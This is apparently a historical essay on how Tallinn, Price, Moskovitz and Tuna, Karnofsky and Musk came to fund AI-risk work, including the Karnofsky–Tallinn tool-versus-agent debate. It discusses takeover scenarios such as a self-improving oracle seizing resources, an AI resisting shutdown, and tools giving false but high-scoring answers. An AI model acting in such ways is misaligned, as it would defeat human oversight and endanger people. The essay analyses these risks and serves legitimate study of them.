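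Price later wrote about this in the New York Times. As Tallinn recalled the column in 2018, Price had already heard the arguments many times, but began to take them seriously because Tallinn, who had a reputation for practical work in software, did. Tallinn himself had accepted the same arguments from a stranger with no credentials, after months of checking them.

Price had some reason to give Tallinn's opinion weight. If an experienced programmer thinks software could redesign itself, the idea is less likely to be a beginner's mistake. But Tallinn was known for file sharing and internet calls, work that would not have taught him much about how AI develops. His views on AI also came largely from Yudkowsky. Price was hearing Yudkowsky's argument again from a more reputable source, so he should not have counted Tallinn's opinion as independent evidence.

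Tallinn also explained the danger to other people in a way he might not have accepted himself. Popular Science reported that he relies on metaphors unless he is talking to other programmers. He says that superintelligence is to people as people are to gorillas, or that AI could get rid of us as swiftly as humans cut down trees. These comparisons are easy to remember, but they assume that an AI has already become far more powerful than people, a point Yudkowsky and Hanson debated for weeks.

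### The Cambridge centre

In 2012 Tallinn and Price founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with Martin Rees, an astronomer who sits in the House of Lords. Riley also dates the founding to 2012 in *Episode 61*, a podcast interview with Price. They first called it the Cambridge Project for Existential Risk. Tallinn initially contributed close to $200,000, nearly forty times his first cheque to the Singularity Institute. He admired Rees's skill at judging how strange a message the public would accept.

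The centre made AI risk a research subject at a famous university, alongside climate change, nuclear war and bioweapons, which already had academic standing. Tallinn told Popular Science that the other subjects were "really just gateway drugs". He hoped that people who came because of a familiar danger would stay to work on AI.

The centre's public case was much more modest than Yudkowsky's. BioEdge's *Universal bereavement, an inspiring achievement* quotes an early statement by the Cambridge group, which listed AI alongside biotechnology, nanotechnology and climate change. The group thought the seriousness of these risks was hard to assess, and that this was itself a cause for concern given the stakes. The statement gives no reason to put AI first, as Tallinn did, and someone could agree with all of it and still side with Hanson about self-improving AI.

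Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the centre's executive director, was just as careful in *Managing Extreme Technological Risk*, Sergay's interview for the Templeton World Charity Foundation. Asked which risks kept him awake, he began with nuclear war and climate change. He thought that current AI could not cause a catastrophe for humanity, but that AI might be very different in 20 to 50 years and at least some groups should prepare. This claim was weaker than the one in Tallinn's email, but a university could comfortably support it.

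Another funder, the Templeton foundation, supported Price's work at the centre, even though Yudkowsky had concluded in 2002 that most large foundations were too afraid of looking foolish to fund his own work.

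## How did Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna come to fund AI risk?

Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation was the kind Yudkowsky had hoped to find in 2002, because its two founders controlled it and could act without a cautious committee. They first settled on a way of choosing causes, and then on an adviser who shared it, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell. AI risk became one of their causes largely through him, whereas Tallinn had come to it by reading Yudkowsky.

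### A fortune without a cause

Moskovitz left Facebook in 2008 to start Asana, which makes software for managing work. The next year he met Tuna, a Wall Street Journal reporter, on a blind date. In *Our Story*, a letter from about 2025, they recall realising early on that they both wanted to use their money to help others as much as they could. They were the youngest people to sign the Giving Pledge, a promise by billionaires to donate half of their wealth. Forbes estimated their wealth at more than $9 billion, according to *Wringing the Most Good Out of a Facebook Fortune* (O'Neil, 2015).

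Moskovitz was busy running Asana, so Tuna did the research. She left the Journal in 2010 and treated philanthropy like a reporting assignment, reading its history and interviewing hundreds of people. Most told her to follow her passions, which was little help because she and Moskovitz wanted to know where their money would do the most good.

Moskovitz and Tuna created Good Ventures in May 2011. In the foundation's first blog post, *Our Vision, Mission & Initial Approach to Giving*, Tuna called their lack of preconceptions a "blank slate" and counted it as an asset. She named three starting points, none of them AI: cost-effective ways to improve people's lives, policies that expand personal freedom, and more effective and transparent philanthropy.

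Tuna and Moskovitz came slightly closer in *Our Vision & Values*, an undated early letter. They hoped to reduce the risks that threaten to derail human progress, and they listed future lives among those they valued. Both ideas support giving money to prevent extinction, but many people hold them without thinking AI is dangerous.

### From Singer to GiveWell

Tuna learned of GiveWell in late 2010 from *The Life You Can Save*, a book by Peter Singer, a philosopher who argues that wealthy people should give more to those in need. Around the same time, a mutual friend introduced her to Karnofsky. The friend may have been Daniela Amodei, who is Karnofsky's wife and whom 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* describes as a co-founder and president of the AI company Anthropic. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moskovitz thanked "Daniela", presumably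 Amodei, for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for the first meeting.

The couple remember one conversation with Karnofsky as a turning point. He told them that iodine deficiency, a leading cause of intellectual disability, is easy to prevent by adding iodine to salt. They wondered how many other problems like this were out there.

Tuna's account from the time also has nothing about AI. In *Guest post from Cari Tuna*, published in December 2011, she praised the rigour and openness of GiveWell, whose board she had joined that April. She also announced $500,000 for the Against Malaria Foundation and $250,000 for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative, GiveWell's two top recommendations. When a reader asked what other sources she found useful, she named research on poverty, including Abhijit Banerjee and Esther Duflo's *Poor Economics*, and several guides to strategic giving. She didn't mention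 Yudkowsky or Bostrom, but the question was about advice for donors, so she might have left them out even if she had read them.

Tuna thought GiveWell's main advantage was that it made specific recommendations and explained them in detail, while other sources left donors to work out for themselves where to give. After a year of talking to other philanthropists, she told Karnofsky that GiveWell seemed the closest match to Good Ventures' values. Karnofsky (2012) reported this in *GiveWell and Good Ventures*, where he announced that the two organisations, both willing to consider any cause, would "act as a single team".

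Their joint work grew out of GiveWell Labs, which GiveWell announced in 2011. It became the Open Philanthropy Project in August 2014, according to *Cari Tuna*, a biographical entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find the ways of doing the most good. Tuna told O'Neil that she and her colleagues did not agree with everything its members said.

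GiveWell looked for charities that were almost sure to work, whereas Open Philanthropy expected many of its grants to fail and hoped that a few would succeed spectacularly. Karnofsky's team had earned Tuna's trust by checking evidence on bed nets and deworming, and she now trusted it on subjects where such evidence did not exist. This was reasonable up to a point, since people who reason carefully and admit mistakes in one field will probably do so in another. But Ted Miguel, an economist at Berkeley, warned O'Neil that it is hard to develop expertise in areas as different as asteroids, criminal justice and global health.

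### Three questions about any cause

Open Philanthropy judged opportunities by how many people a problem affected and how badly (importance), how little money and attention it already got (neglectedness), and how likely more money was to change anything (tractability).

In a 2023 podcast interview transcribed by Ferriss, *Dustin Moskovitz, Co-Founder of Asana and Facebook*, Moskovitz called his approach cause agnosticism, which means starting with the aim of doing the most good rather than with a favourite subject such as education or climate. He said a donor who arrives late should look for important work that others have left undone. He admitted that the results sometimes look very strange.

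Suppose a donor has $10 million to spend on either a common disease or an unlikely catastrophe.

| | Disease | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Importance | 600,000 deaths a year | 1% chance of a billion deaths, or 10 million on average |
| Neglectedness | Others spend $4 billion a year | Others spend $10 million a year |
| Tractability | Doubling the spending prevents 400,000 deaths | Doubling the spending cuts the risk by a thousandth |
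| Effect of the donor's $10 million | 1,000 deaths prevented | 10,000 deaths prevented on average |

The gift adds 0.25 per cent to spending on the disease. If the benefit rises in proportion, it prevents 0.25 per cent of 400,000 deaths, or 1,000. The same gift doubles spending on the catastrophe and lowers its probability from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent. That is a one in 100,000 chance of saving a billion people, or 10,000 lives on average.

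Under this method, Moskovitz and Tuna could choose AI risk as a cause before either held a strong view on it. They only had to think that the danger was possible, that few others were paying to reduce it, and that money might help. A donor could accept all of this and still be 99 per cent sure that the catastrophe would never happen.

The answer depends heavily on how much doubling the spending would cut the risk. If it cut the risk by only one part in 100,000, the gift would save 100 lives on average, a tenth as many as giving to the disease would save. Nobody could measure this for AI risk in 2015. The advantage of giving to prevent the catastrophe also shrinks as others spend more on it. If they already spent $1 billion a year, and doubling that still cut the risk by a thousandth, the $10 million would again save only 100 lives on average.

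Other donors may have neglected a cause because they overlooked it, or because they examined it and found little worth funding, so neglect can also be a misleading sign. Karnofsky at first suspected that experts had good reasons for ignoring AI risk.

William Schambra of the Hudson Institute told O'Neil that trying to calculate how many future lives a donor could save by preventing catastrophes was "a total crock", and that almost nobody would find such philanthropy compelling. He could be right about its limited appeal even if the calculation were sound. His objection to the calculation is stronger when it includes trillions of people who might one day exist. The example above leaves them out, and Moskovitz told Ferriss that he also prefers not to go far into future generations, because he thinks the threats are close enough to affect people alive today.

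Open Philanthropy's choice of causes involved more than multiplying three numbers and funding the highest result. *Good Ventures*, a Stanford teaching case (Arrillaga-Andreessen and Murray, 2015), describes how Tuna and GiveWell narrowed down possible causes through shallow, medium and deep investigations, so they could take a first look at a strange cause with little effort. Tuna told O'Neil that she did not think there was an objectively best cause, and that they were trying to make the best bets they could.

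Funding for work on AI risk was small at first. Open Philanthropy had made $15.4 million in grants by December 2015, and its August 2015 grant to the Future of Life Institute was about 8 per cent of that. In the same August, Good Ventures gave $25 million to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households.

### Who made the decisions

Under the 2012 partnership, Good Ventures and GiveWell each kept full control of its own money. Where their interests overlapped, they shared one list of priorities and divided the work by consensus. If somebody brought Tuna a proposal in an area GiveWell was handling, she passed it on instead of evaluating it herself. If the two organizations could not agree, each could act independently, although Karnofsky said this had not yet happened.

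The donors kept a veto, but the staff made many of the decisions. By late 2015 ten people worked on the project full time and another twenty part time. For some causes, they hired a specialist and gave that person wide discretion. Karnofsky told O'Neil that nobody could really understand the criminal-justice grants without knowing why they had trusted Chloe Cockburn in particular to act as their agent.

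Karnofsky wrote in *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (September 2016) that Open Philanthropy had designed its process to give major weight to the views of its leaders and programme officers. He described his own shift from sceptic to advocate as a major factor in its decision to work on AI risk. He did not say that Moskovitz or Tuna had changed their minds first, or had pressed him to change his.

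Tuna was more involved than Moskovitz. She oversaw the foundation from day to day, while he remained chief executive of Asana until 2025. That October, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*, he said he had sometimes disagreed with Open Philanthropy's programme officers about AI but lacked the time to pursue his side of the argument. He gave no dates, so he may have been describing a period after the two began funding work on AI risk. Still, his account suggests that the staff's view could prevail when one of the two donors had doubts.

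Moskovitz credits his adviser, Karnofsky, with the choice of subject. In the forum comment, written about fourteen years after the first meeting, he said that other advisers probably would not have mentioned AI or farm animal welfare. That may well be true of the advisers Tuna had interviewed. But Moskovitz had been investing in AI since before Good Ventures existed, so Karnofsky was not his only link to it.

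### What they believed, and when

The company was Vicarious, which wanted to build software that learns like a person. According to a TechCrunch report quoted in *Strong AI Startup Raises $15M*, Moskovitz backed it when it launched in February 2011. The Next Web's *AI-focused Vicarious lands $15m from Dustin Moskovitz, others* (2012) also lists him as an investor in its first institutional round. In August 2012, Vicarious (2012) announced that it had raised another $15 million. An investment firm that Moskovitz had set up to earn money for the foundation led the round, and Moskovitz joined the board. Thiel's Founders Fund also invested.

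The table separates what he and Tuna said about AI at the time from what they remembered later.

| When they spoke | Who | View of AI | Period described | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | Moskovitz | It could improve all lives and transform every industry | The present | Vicarious |
| August 2012 | Tuna | The right people must bring it into the world | The present | Vicarious |
| 2023 | Moskovitz | The risks are very serious, but less likely to occur than Yudkowsky thinks | The present | Ferriss |
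| October 2025 | Moskovitz | He dismissed the danger as "sci-fi" | About 2012 | Stratechery |
| October 2025 | Moskovitz | He thought language models would never scale | About 2019 | Stratechery |
| October 2025 | Moskovitz | AI is really dangerous, and powerful systems may arrive soon | The present | Stratechery |
| About 2025 | Both | Increasingly powerful AI is an emerging threat | The present | Moskovitz and Tuna |

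The 2012 statements come from an investor's press release, where readers wouldn't expect a warning about extinction. Tuna's remark about "the right people" could reflect some worry about the wrong people, but it could equally be a compliment to the company's founders, whom she went on to thank.

Moskovitz later said that he had heard about AI risk from people in effective altruism by about 2012, but had thought developers would keep a dangerous AI off the internet and turn it off if it caused trouble. He now calls this reasoning "so dumb", because the first thing developers did was connect their systems to the internet. He had also assumed that nobody would give an AI a destructive goal, until somebody made ChaosGPT and told it to destroy the world.

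At least some of the evidence that Moskovitz now finds convincing cannot explain why he and Tuna began funding work on AI risk. ChaosGPT, for example, appeared in 2023, eight years after Open Philanthropy's first grant in that area.

Moskovitz also described checking his own predictions about AI. Around the time of GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in 2019, he was saying that language models could not do maths and would never scale. He later looked back and found that he had been totally wrong. Tallinn had looked for a flaw in an argument, whereas Moskovitz compared his forecasts with what happened. This took longer, but it could expose a false assumption about the world that careful reading might miss.

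Moskovitz remembers dates only approximately. He told Stratechery that he had been investing in AI since 2012, but reports from the time show that he started a year earlier. He could also have believed in 2019 that advanced AI would be dangerous while doubting that language models would scale enough to produce it.

By 2023 Moskovitz's views were much clearer. He told Ferriss that language models might soon help people make biological weapons, and that a powerful system might resist being shut down because it could not achieve its goal once it was off. He thought people could solve such problems but might not have enough time. The Singularity Institute had wanted safety work to start early for the same reason. He was still enthusiastic about AI, and compared safety work to wearing a seatbelt on the way to somewhere you want to go.

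The record does not show when Moskovitz was convinced. He dismissed the danger in about 2012 and took it very seriously by 2023, and Open Philanthropy began spending the couple's money on AI risk between those dates. He may have accepted enough of the case by 2015 to think the grant worthwhile, or he may simply have trusted Karnofsky and Tuna.

There is even less evidence about Tuna. In their letter, the founders say that their work on AI began years before ChatGPT, but not what persuaded either of them to start it. Tuna's biography for Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy Innovation Summit 2025* (2025) lists her focus areas as including potential risks from advanced AI, global health and farm animal welfare. This confirms that she funds work on AI risk, but she could have chosen all three areas by the same method without ever feeling as strongly about AI as Tallinn did.

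## Why did the same arguments fail with GiveWell until 2012?

Karnofsky had known the arguments about AI risk for years before he recommended spending Moskovitz and Tuna's money on reducing it. In 2007 he met Michael Vassar, later a prominent figure at the Singularity Institute, and Carl Shulman, later a co-author of its 2010 paper. They introduced him to Yudkowsky's ideas and to a roughly five-page essay in which Bostrom argued that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good.

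Karnofsky described his reaction in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, the long document behind his September 2016 post. He found the subject fascinating and thought it deserved more serious attention than it was getting. He accepted that extremely powerful AI was possible in principle, that it could be among the most important developments in history, and that nobody had a particular reason to assume it would share human values. But he didn't think anybody should give the institute money.

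### What the experts' silence meant

Karnofsky felt unqualified to judge the rest of the argument, so he looked at who else believed it. Almost nobody with relevant expertise endorsed the institute, and he considered this the most important fact about it. He reasoned that if the topic mattered as much as Yudkowsky thought, there ought to be experts on it. Since they weren't supporting the institute, he guessed that they had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to engage.

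This inference is reasonable only if the experts have looked at the question. If a hundred engineers won't sign a bridge design, that suggests the design is bad only if they have seen the drawings. In 2007 Karnofsky assumed that the relevant experts had considered the danger, and he did not begin asking AI researchers about it in a formal investigation until 2014.

He also thought people at the institute were unrealistic in believing they might build a general AI themselves, well ahead of any other group. When he tried the community's arguments on friends, they usually said the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". He distrusted his own interest in the arguments too. He enjoyed the way the writers of Overcoming Bias spelled out every reason for a belief, and he suspected that he and they both overrated arguments presented that way.

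Karnofsky thought that any one person's reasoning was extremely unreliable, and that people usually reach good ideas by trying something, seeing how it goes and adjusting. He would therefore have given much less weight than Tallinn did to failing to find a flaw in an untested argument.

Some of his contacts accused him of rejecting their ideas just because they sounded absurd. He thought about this at the time, and in 2016 he acknowledged that it may have been a factor, even a major one. He may have described his motives too neatly in hindsight, but his account is consistent with what he wrote in June 2010, when he told GiveWell readers that it was a shame so many people laughed off the subject. He planned to attend that year's Singularity Summit and said he could change his mind in either direction.

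### A bomb, or perhaps no bomb

In early 2011 GiveWell began thinking about giving that could not rely on proven programmes, and more people were asking Karnofsky whether to donate to the institute. He put more effort into the question, mostly in his own time. On 10 May he spoke to Tallinn by phone. Dario Amodei, who helped GiveWell with the mathematics of its estimates and now runs Anthropic, joined the call.

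*Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains a paraphrase of the call followed by six weeks of emails. Both men edited the paraphrase, and Tallinn reworded some of his answers, so the emails are better evidence of how the argument went.

Karnofsky first asked what useful work the institute had produced. Tallinn said he knew little about its research, and that the institute's most important contribution was pointing out the problem. He hoped it would go on to develop tools such as tripwires, hidden mechanisms that shut an AI down if it behaves unexpectedly. Karnofsky compared this to designing Facebook before the internet was in use, or even before anybody had built a computer.

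Tallinn replied that he gave double-digit probabilities to people dying in an AI disaster and to a hard takeoff this century. He felt like somebody with a terminal disease who would rather try an imperfect treatment than do nothing. He proposed that they spend a day comparing the reasons behind their estimates.

He then compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that this assumed too much understanding. There might be no bomb, or it might look very different from what they imagined, and the actions they associated with defusing it might be the most likely to set it off. He thought the terms "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were so vague that they probably wouldn't apply to what actually happened. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have nothing useful to tell the bomb squad, and should work on other important problems.

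Tallinn answered that intelligence was obviously explosive, given what people had done to the planet in 100,000 years. He thought that anyone who claimed the institute's work could not help had to prove it. But the history of human intelligence doesn't answer Amodei's objection. Amodei doubted that anybody knew enough to make the outcome of AI safer, but he had not denied that AI could transform the world.

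Tallinn also tried to supply the endorsements Karnofsky felt were missing. He quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead developer of general AI, as telling an Oxford conference that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. He also vouched for the institute's staff himself, as a lifelong programmer. One conference remark and one donor's recommendation were some evidence, but far less than the broad expert agreement that Karnofsky said could change his mind.

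### Google Maps doesn't drive the car

Most of the emails were about a machine that only answers questions, known as an oracle. Karnofsky asked why a computer that could predict the results of different actions should not simply report them. Tallinn warned that even working out an answer could be dangerous, since a powerful system might turn the whole planet into computing hardware to do it.

Karnofsky pictured something much simpler. Once people understood arithmetic well enough to program it, computers quickly surpassed them without rewriting their own code. If people came to understand prediction equally well, a computer could do that better too. Tallinn admitted that he had never considered this scenario. The next day he suggested three ways it could turn out:

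- The oracle can't predict what changes to its own code would do. In that case it isn't really more powerful than its makers, and there is no takeoff.
- The oracle can predict the effects of such changes, and makes them to gain more power. This is the familiar hard takeoff.
- The oracle could improve itself but doesn't, perhaps because of some protective mechanism. Tallinn thought this was unstable, because anybody could connect it to a trivial program with a goal. His example was a program that keeps asking which data to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere.

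Karnofsky saw no need for a protective mechanism, because a program that makes a prediction and prints it has no instruction to do anything else. Google Maps, for example, recommends a route without driving the car. Tallinn accepted the correction and reworded his third case. He also agreed that the institute's research would probably not help much once such a machine existed, although it might help someone build a safe AI first.

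Karnofsky then sketched the program, which works out what the user wants, goes through the possible actions, predicts the result of each, and reports the action that scores best. He asked Tallinn which part worried him, and Tallinn picked the prediction. To predict well on every subject, that part would need to be a general AI itself, so Tallinn thought Karnofsky had hidden all the hard problems in it. Karnofsky replied that people imagine the results of actions all the time without taking those actions.

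By late June they had narrowed the dispute considerably.

| Question | Tallinn | Karnofsky |
|---|---|---|
| Could general AI arrive within 20 years? | At least a 10% chance | Not an unreasonable estimate |
| Is a "Google Maps" general AI possible? | Yes | Yes, and probably the first kind |
| Could it improve its own code? | Very likely, because a mind unlike ours would find easy gains | Perhaps, though evolution had a huge head start |
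| Would people let it act on its own? | Plausibly, since connecting it is easy and rivals would be competing | Probably easy to do, but unlikely if it was unsafe |
| Would the institute's work matter? | Yes, unless Karnofsky was right on every other point | Very probably not |

Karnofsky called his machine enormously dangerous because it would help its owner get whatever he wanted, including superweapons. But he thought a greedy owner would have no use for research on friendly AI, and a well-meaning one who accepted checks on his power would not need it.

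Tallinn finally summarised Karnofsky's position as being at least 99 per cent certain that the first general AI would be an oracle, would have no side effects, and would never help to create another kind of AI. Tallinn gave this combination less than a 10 per cent chance because it contained "too many ANDs", and probably less than 1 per cent once he considered the other evidence. Karnofsky said that wasn't exactly his view. He thought the most likely outcome was that specialised AI would make the institute's work obsolete before general AI arrived. He also thought it quite possible that the whole conversation would look silly in 50 years.

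Tallinn and Karnofsky each thought the other was relying on a long chain of assumptions. Karnofsky pointed out that anybody can reword a prediction so that it seems to require any number of things to go right. He concluded that they disagreed about philosophy and how people would behave, and hardly at all about computer science. They also put the burden of proof in different places because they were in different positions. Tallinn thought he was trying to avoid being killed, so he wanted a strong reason before stopping any work that might help. Karnofsky was comparing charities, and a charity normally has to show that it deserves the money more than the others do.

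### Tools and agents

In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* on Less Wrong, the forum that had grown up around Yudkowsky's essays. It explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. His colleagues agreed with the conclusion but had not necessarily considered each argument, so he took responsibility for the arguments himself.

Cari Tuna reviewed a draft three months before her remark about the right people bringing AI into the world. She may not have agreed with the draft, but she had read its detailed discussion of AI catastrophe, so it is a little more likely that her remark was made with the wrong people in mind too.

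Karnofsky had three objections to the institute's argument. The first was that an all-powerful AI would be extremely dangerous even if its makers had tried to give it human values. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the proof that it was safe, he put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He quoted a Less Wrong comment by Wei Dai, who noted that cryptographers were still finding errors in their security proofs after decades of practice.

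The institute largely shared this fear, so it wanted people working on the problem full time. In his reply that June, Yudkowsky said that proposed designs tend to go wrong once somebody states them precisely, and that it takes specialists to find the errors. That is a good argument for training specialists, but it doesn't show that they could ever make an all-powerful machine safe enough to switch on.

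Karnofsky's best-known objection rested on the distinction between tool AI and agent AI, which he developed from his emails with Tallinn. Both calculate which action would best achieve an aim. A tool then shows the user the result and explains it, whereas an agent carries out the action. If asked to cut a hospital's waiting times, a tool would display a new timetable and its likely effects, and an agent would start moving the appointments.

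Karnofsky thought that nearly all existing software worked as a tool or could easily be made to. A tool has no goal of its own that deceiving the user would serve. People could inspect its reasoning, test it, and even ask it how to build a safe agent. He believed the institute's assumption that a general AI must be an agent promoted a more dangerous approach than ordinary software development. He thought the institute's work would most likely not affect the risk of extinction, but would increase that risk if it had any effect.

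Yudkowsky disputed almost every part of this. He said that building a safe tool would take mostly the same skills as building a safe agent, because both need an accurate model of the world and of the user. He also argued that reporting a plan is harder than it sounds. If a tool recommends a DNA sequence for a protein meant to cure cancer, and nobody can check that the protein will fold as predicted, the user has to take the answer on trust, and human approval adds little protection. If the programmers score the tool's advice only by its results, false information could score higher than the truth.

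He also gave examples of software that acts without asking. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders faster than any person could approve them. People allow this when waiting for approval would take too long. The examples weaken Karnofsky's claim that software is normally a tool, but they don't show that people would take the same risk with a machine that could kill everybody.

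Karnofsky had come to suspect that the tool idea was the missing counterargument that explained why experts ignored the institute. No institute supporter had given him a good answer to it, and friends in technical fields often found it intuitive. Yudkowsky's most damaging point was that leading AI researchers, including John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, had not proposed it as the obvious solution. The standard AI textbook had three and a half pages on the danger and didn't mention it. So if the experts did have a strong reason for ignoring the institute, it was probably not the tool idea.

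Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's scenario required a sudden jump to general AI. He expected specialised AI to keep improving until people had much better tools for studying the problem or the world had changed too much for earlier theories to apply. He thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the institute's distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be irrelevant, unimportant or meaningless. Combined with his 90 per cent chance of disaster, this leaves less than a 1 per cent chance that the institute's theory would matter and an AI built on it would turn out well. Both numbers were only his judgement, and he admitted that he did not have a tight case.

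Tallinn had already answered part of this in 2011. Specialised AI might well overtake the institute's work, but he thought Karnofsky needed a plausible account of how before relying on it. Karnofsky had suggested an AI that could do only philosophy, at a superhuman level, but such a machine would probably have to be close to general AI already.

Karnofsky said that if the only doubts were the more familiar ones, such as whether general AI was coming soon or would be as powerful as the institute believed, he would have found its case strong enough to invest in. So better evidence that AI was advancing quickly might not have changed his mind.

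### The institute's record

Karnofsky also asked whether the institute's staff were the right people for the job. The institute was attempting something nobody had done before, so a donor had to rely on its staff's ability much more than with GiveWell's usual charities.

Karnofsky found little to reassure him about the institute. It had published few papers for its size, and its core staff seemed to spend most of their time on blog posts and rationality training. He had urged it to produce something outsiders could judge, such as a commercially useful program for speech recognition or translation. Tallinn had thought this was like demanding that a cure for a terminal disease also have some other use. But Karnofsky wanted to test the institute's ability, and a donor without technical training had few other ways to do so.

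Institute supporters had named Thiel and Kurzweil as impressive backers. Karnofsky had watched both speak at Singularity Summits and thought they disagreed with the institute. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, as his interviews confirm. So support from Thiel, the institute's most famous donor, was weak evidence that its argument persuaded people.

Somebody had also stolen $118,803 from the institute, more than a fifth of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky dated the theft to 2009, while Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director since November 2011, dated it to 2010. Muehlhauser said the institute had won court judgments to get much of the money back, and that three or four people now checked its accounts regularly.

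Muehlhauser, who had read a draft of the post, conceded that Karnofsky's complaints about the institute were generally either correct, especially those about its past competence, or ones it had never clearly answered in writing. He put the tool argument in the second group. He listed about twenty improvements since September 2011, including a strategic plan, monthly progress reports and a working donor database. When he arrived as an intern in April 2011, he had felt uncomfortable suggesting that anybody donate. He now felt comfortable asking, though he claimed only that the institute was finally reaching a "basic" level of organisation.

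Tallinn had offered to match donations to the institute only four months before Muehlhauser arrived. He may not have known how badly it was run, or may have thought its subject mattered more. For Karnofsky, poor management was also a reason to doubt the argument. The institute's supporters often credited its staff with unusually good reasoning, and Karnofsky expected people who reasoned so well to have accomplished more.

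Not everybody was satisfied with the reforms. Muehlhauser posted a longer answer, *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute*, in July 2012. A reader commented that they had shown the criticism to a friend who studied accounting, and that the two of them had looked for an outside audit of the institute's finances and couldn't find one. The friend said he would never donate to an organisation without one.

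### "But if there's even a chance"

Many of the institute's supporters told Karnofsky that none of this mattered much. They said even a tiny chance of success would make the institute the best charity in the world, because all of humanity was at stake. Karnofsky thought this was a form of Pascal's Mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginable number of people if you refuse. The stranger can always name a number large enough that paying seems to have the higher expected value, however unlikely you think the threat is. If you always accept this reasoning, anybody can take your money by making a big enough claim.

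The institute's leading figures rejected the argument too. People in its circle had coined the argument's name, and Karnofsky acknowledged in the 2012 post that Yudkowsky and Vassar agreed with him. Tallinn's double-digit estimate was also far from tiny. So the objection applied to the arguments of many of the people asking Karnofsky to support the institute, but not to the best argument for supporting it.

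In GiveWell's *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011), Karnofsky had explained how he would deal with such claims. His first example was that most people would trust a restaurant averaging 4.75 stars from 200 reviews over one with a perfect 5 from three. A beer-rating site he described adjusts for small numbers of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones at its overall average, 3.66. With that adjustment, the restaurant with three reviews would score about 3.97 and the one with 200 would score about 4.70.

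He wanted donors to treat estimates of a charity's value in the same way. A donor starts with a prior, which is the range of results he would expect before seeing the estimate. Suppose that it centres on zero and follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and that the estimate's errors do too. Then:

adjusted value = claimed value × prior variance ÷ (prior variance + error variance)

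Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely values spread around their average. If somebody claims a value of 1,000, the error has a standard deviation of 1,000, and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, then the adjusted value is 1,000 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1,000,000), or about 0.001. In the table, the prior stays the same, while the claimed value and the error's standard deviation change.

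| Claimed value | Standard deviation of the error | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | About 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | About 0.001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | About 0.000001 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | About 1 |

When the error is as large as the claim, a bigger promise is worth less, so the mugger gains nothing by raising his number. This also shows why Karnofsky distrusted the usual way of being cautious, which is to discount a claim by the probability that it is worthless. A donor who thinks a claim of 1,000 is 99.99 per cent likely to be worthless might still value it at 0.1, a hundred times what the formula gives. If the claim rises to a million and the donor applies the same discount, the value rises to 100.

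The last row shows how much the result depends on assuming that the error grows with the claim. That assumption is fair for a mugger, who can make up any number, but less obviously fair for the institute. The number of people alive was a real figure, and the uncertain part of the institute's estimate was how far its work would reduce the danger.

The main objection is to the shape of the prior. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Giving What We Can, a group that recommends charities, agreed that donors should adjust rough estimates. But he said that neither a normal distribution nor a log-normal distribution, which allows more extreme values, was right for cases like Pascal's Mugging. Under a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a true value of even 10 is practically impossible, so the formula nearly rules out an extraordinary result before the donor sees any evidence.

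Suppose instead that one project in 10,000 achieves 1,000 units of good and the others achieve nothing. If an estimate is too rough to distinguish them, each project still has an expected value of 0.1, which is a hundred times the formula's answer and the same as the cautious donor's. Karnofsky himself believed that a few people and ideas have vastly larger effects than the rest, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow bell curve.

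Karnofsky replied that these distributions were more reasonable for existential risks than Ord thought, and that most of his own argument did not depend on them. He was right that rough estimates generally deserve less weight than reliable ones. But to answer the supporters' argument, he also needed the claim that a promise of enormous benefit is worth almost nothing, and that claim does depend on the shape of the prior.

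Karnofsky probably didn't base his view on the formula. He said he trusted his intuitions more than his mathematics, and would likely keep his view even if the mathematics turned out to be wrong. Amodei, who had worked out the formula for him, thought its main use was to show that explicit calculations could mislead. In the comments on the post, he added that the existential risks he took seriously at the time were mainly asteroids and nuclear war.

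In his 2012 post, Karnofsky called preventing global catastrophes a relatively high-potential area for philanthropy, and it was already on GiveWell Labs' agenda. But he thought that withholding money from the institute would probably help its mission more than donating, because it would push the staff to improve. He said donors determined to support the cause could put their money in a fund with "existential risk" in its name and wait for a better organisation to apply.

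## Did Bostrom's book persuade Elon Musk?

In 2012, the year Karnofsky advised donors to wait for a better organisation, Elon Musk heard about AI risk from somebody who was trying to build advanced AI. By the time he recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in the summer of 2014, he had bought shares in two AI companies, tried to stop Google buying one of them, and called AI dangerous on television. The usual story of his conversion starts that summer, when he read the book. Within six months he had promised $10 million for research on AI safety.

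### Lunch at the rocket factory

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, warned Musk about the risks of AI. *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation by Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), traced how the two met. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel, whose venture firm put about $2.25 million into DeepMind and became its first major investor. About two years later, Hassabis met Musk at a conference run by Thiel's fund and secured a tour of SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. So Yudkowsky and Thiel indirectly helped the warning reach Musk.

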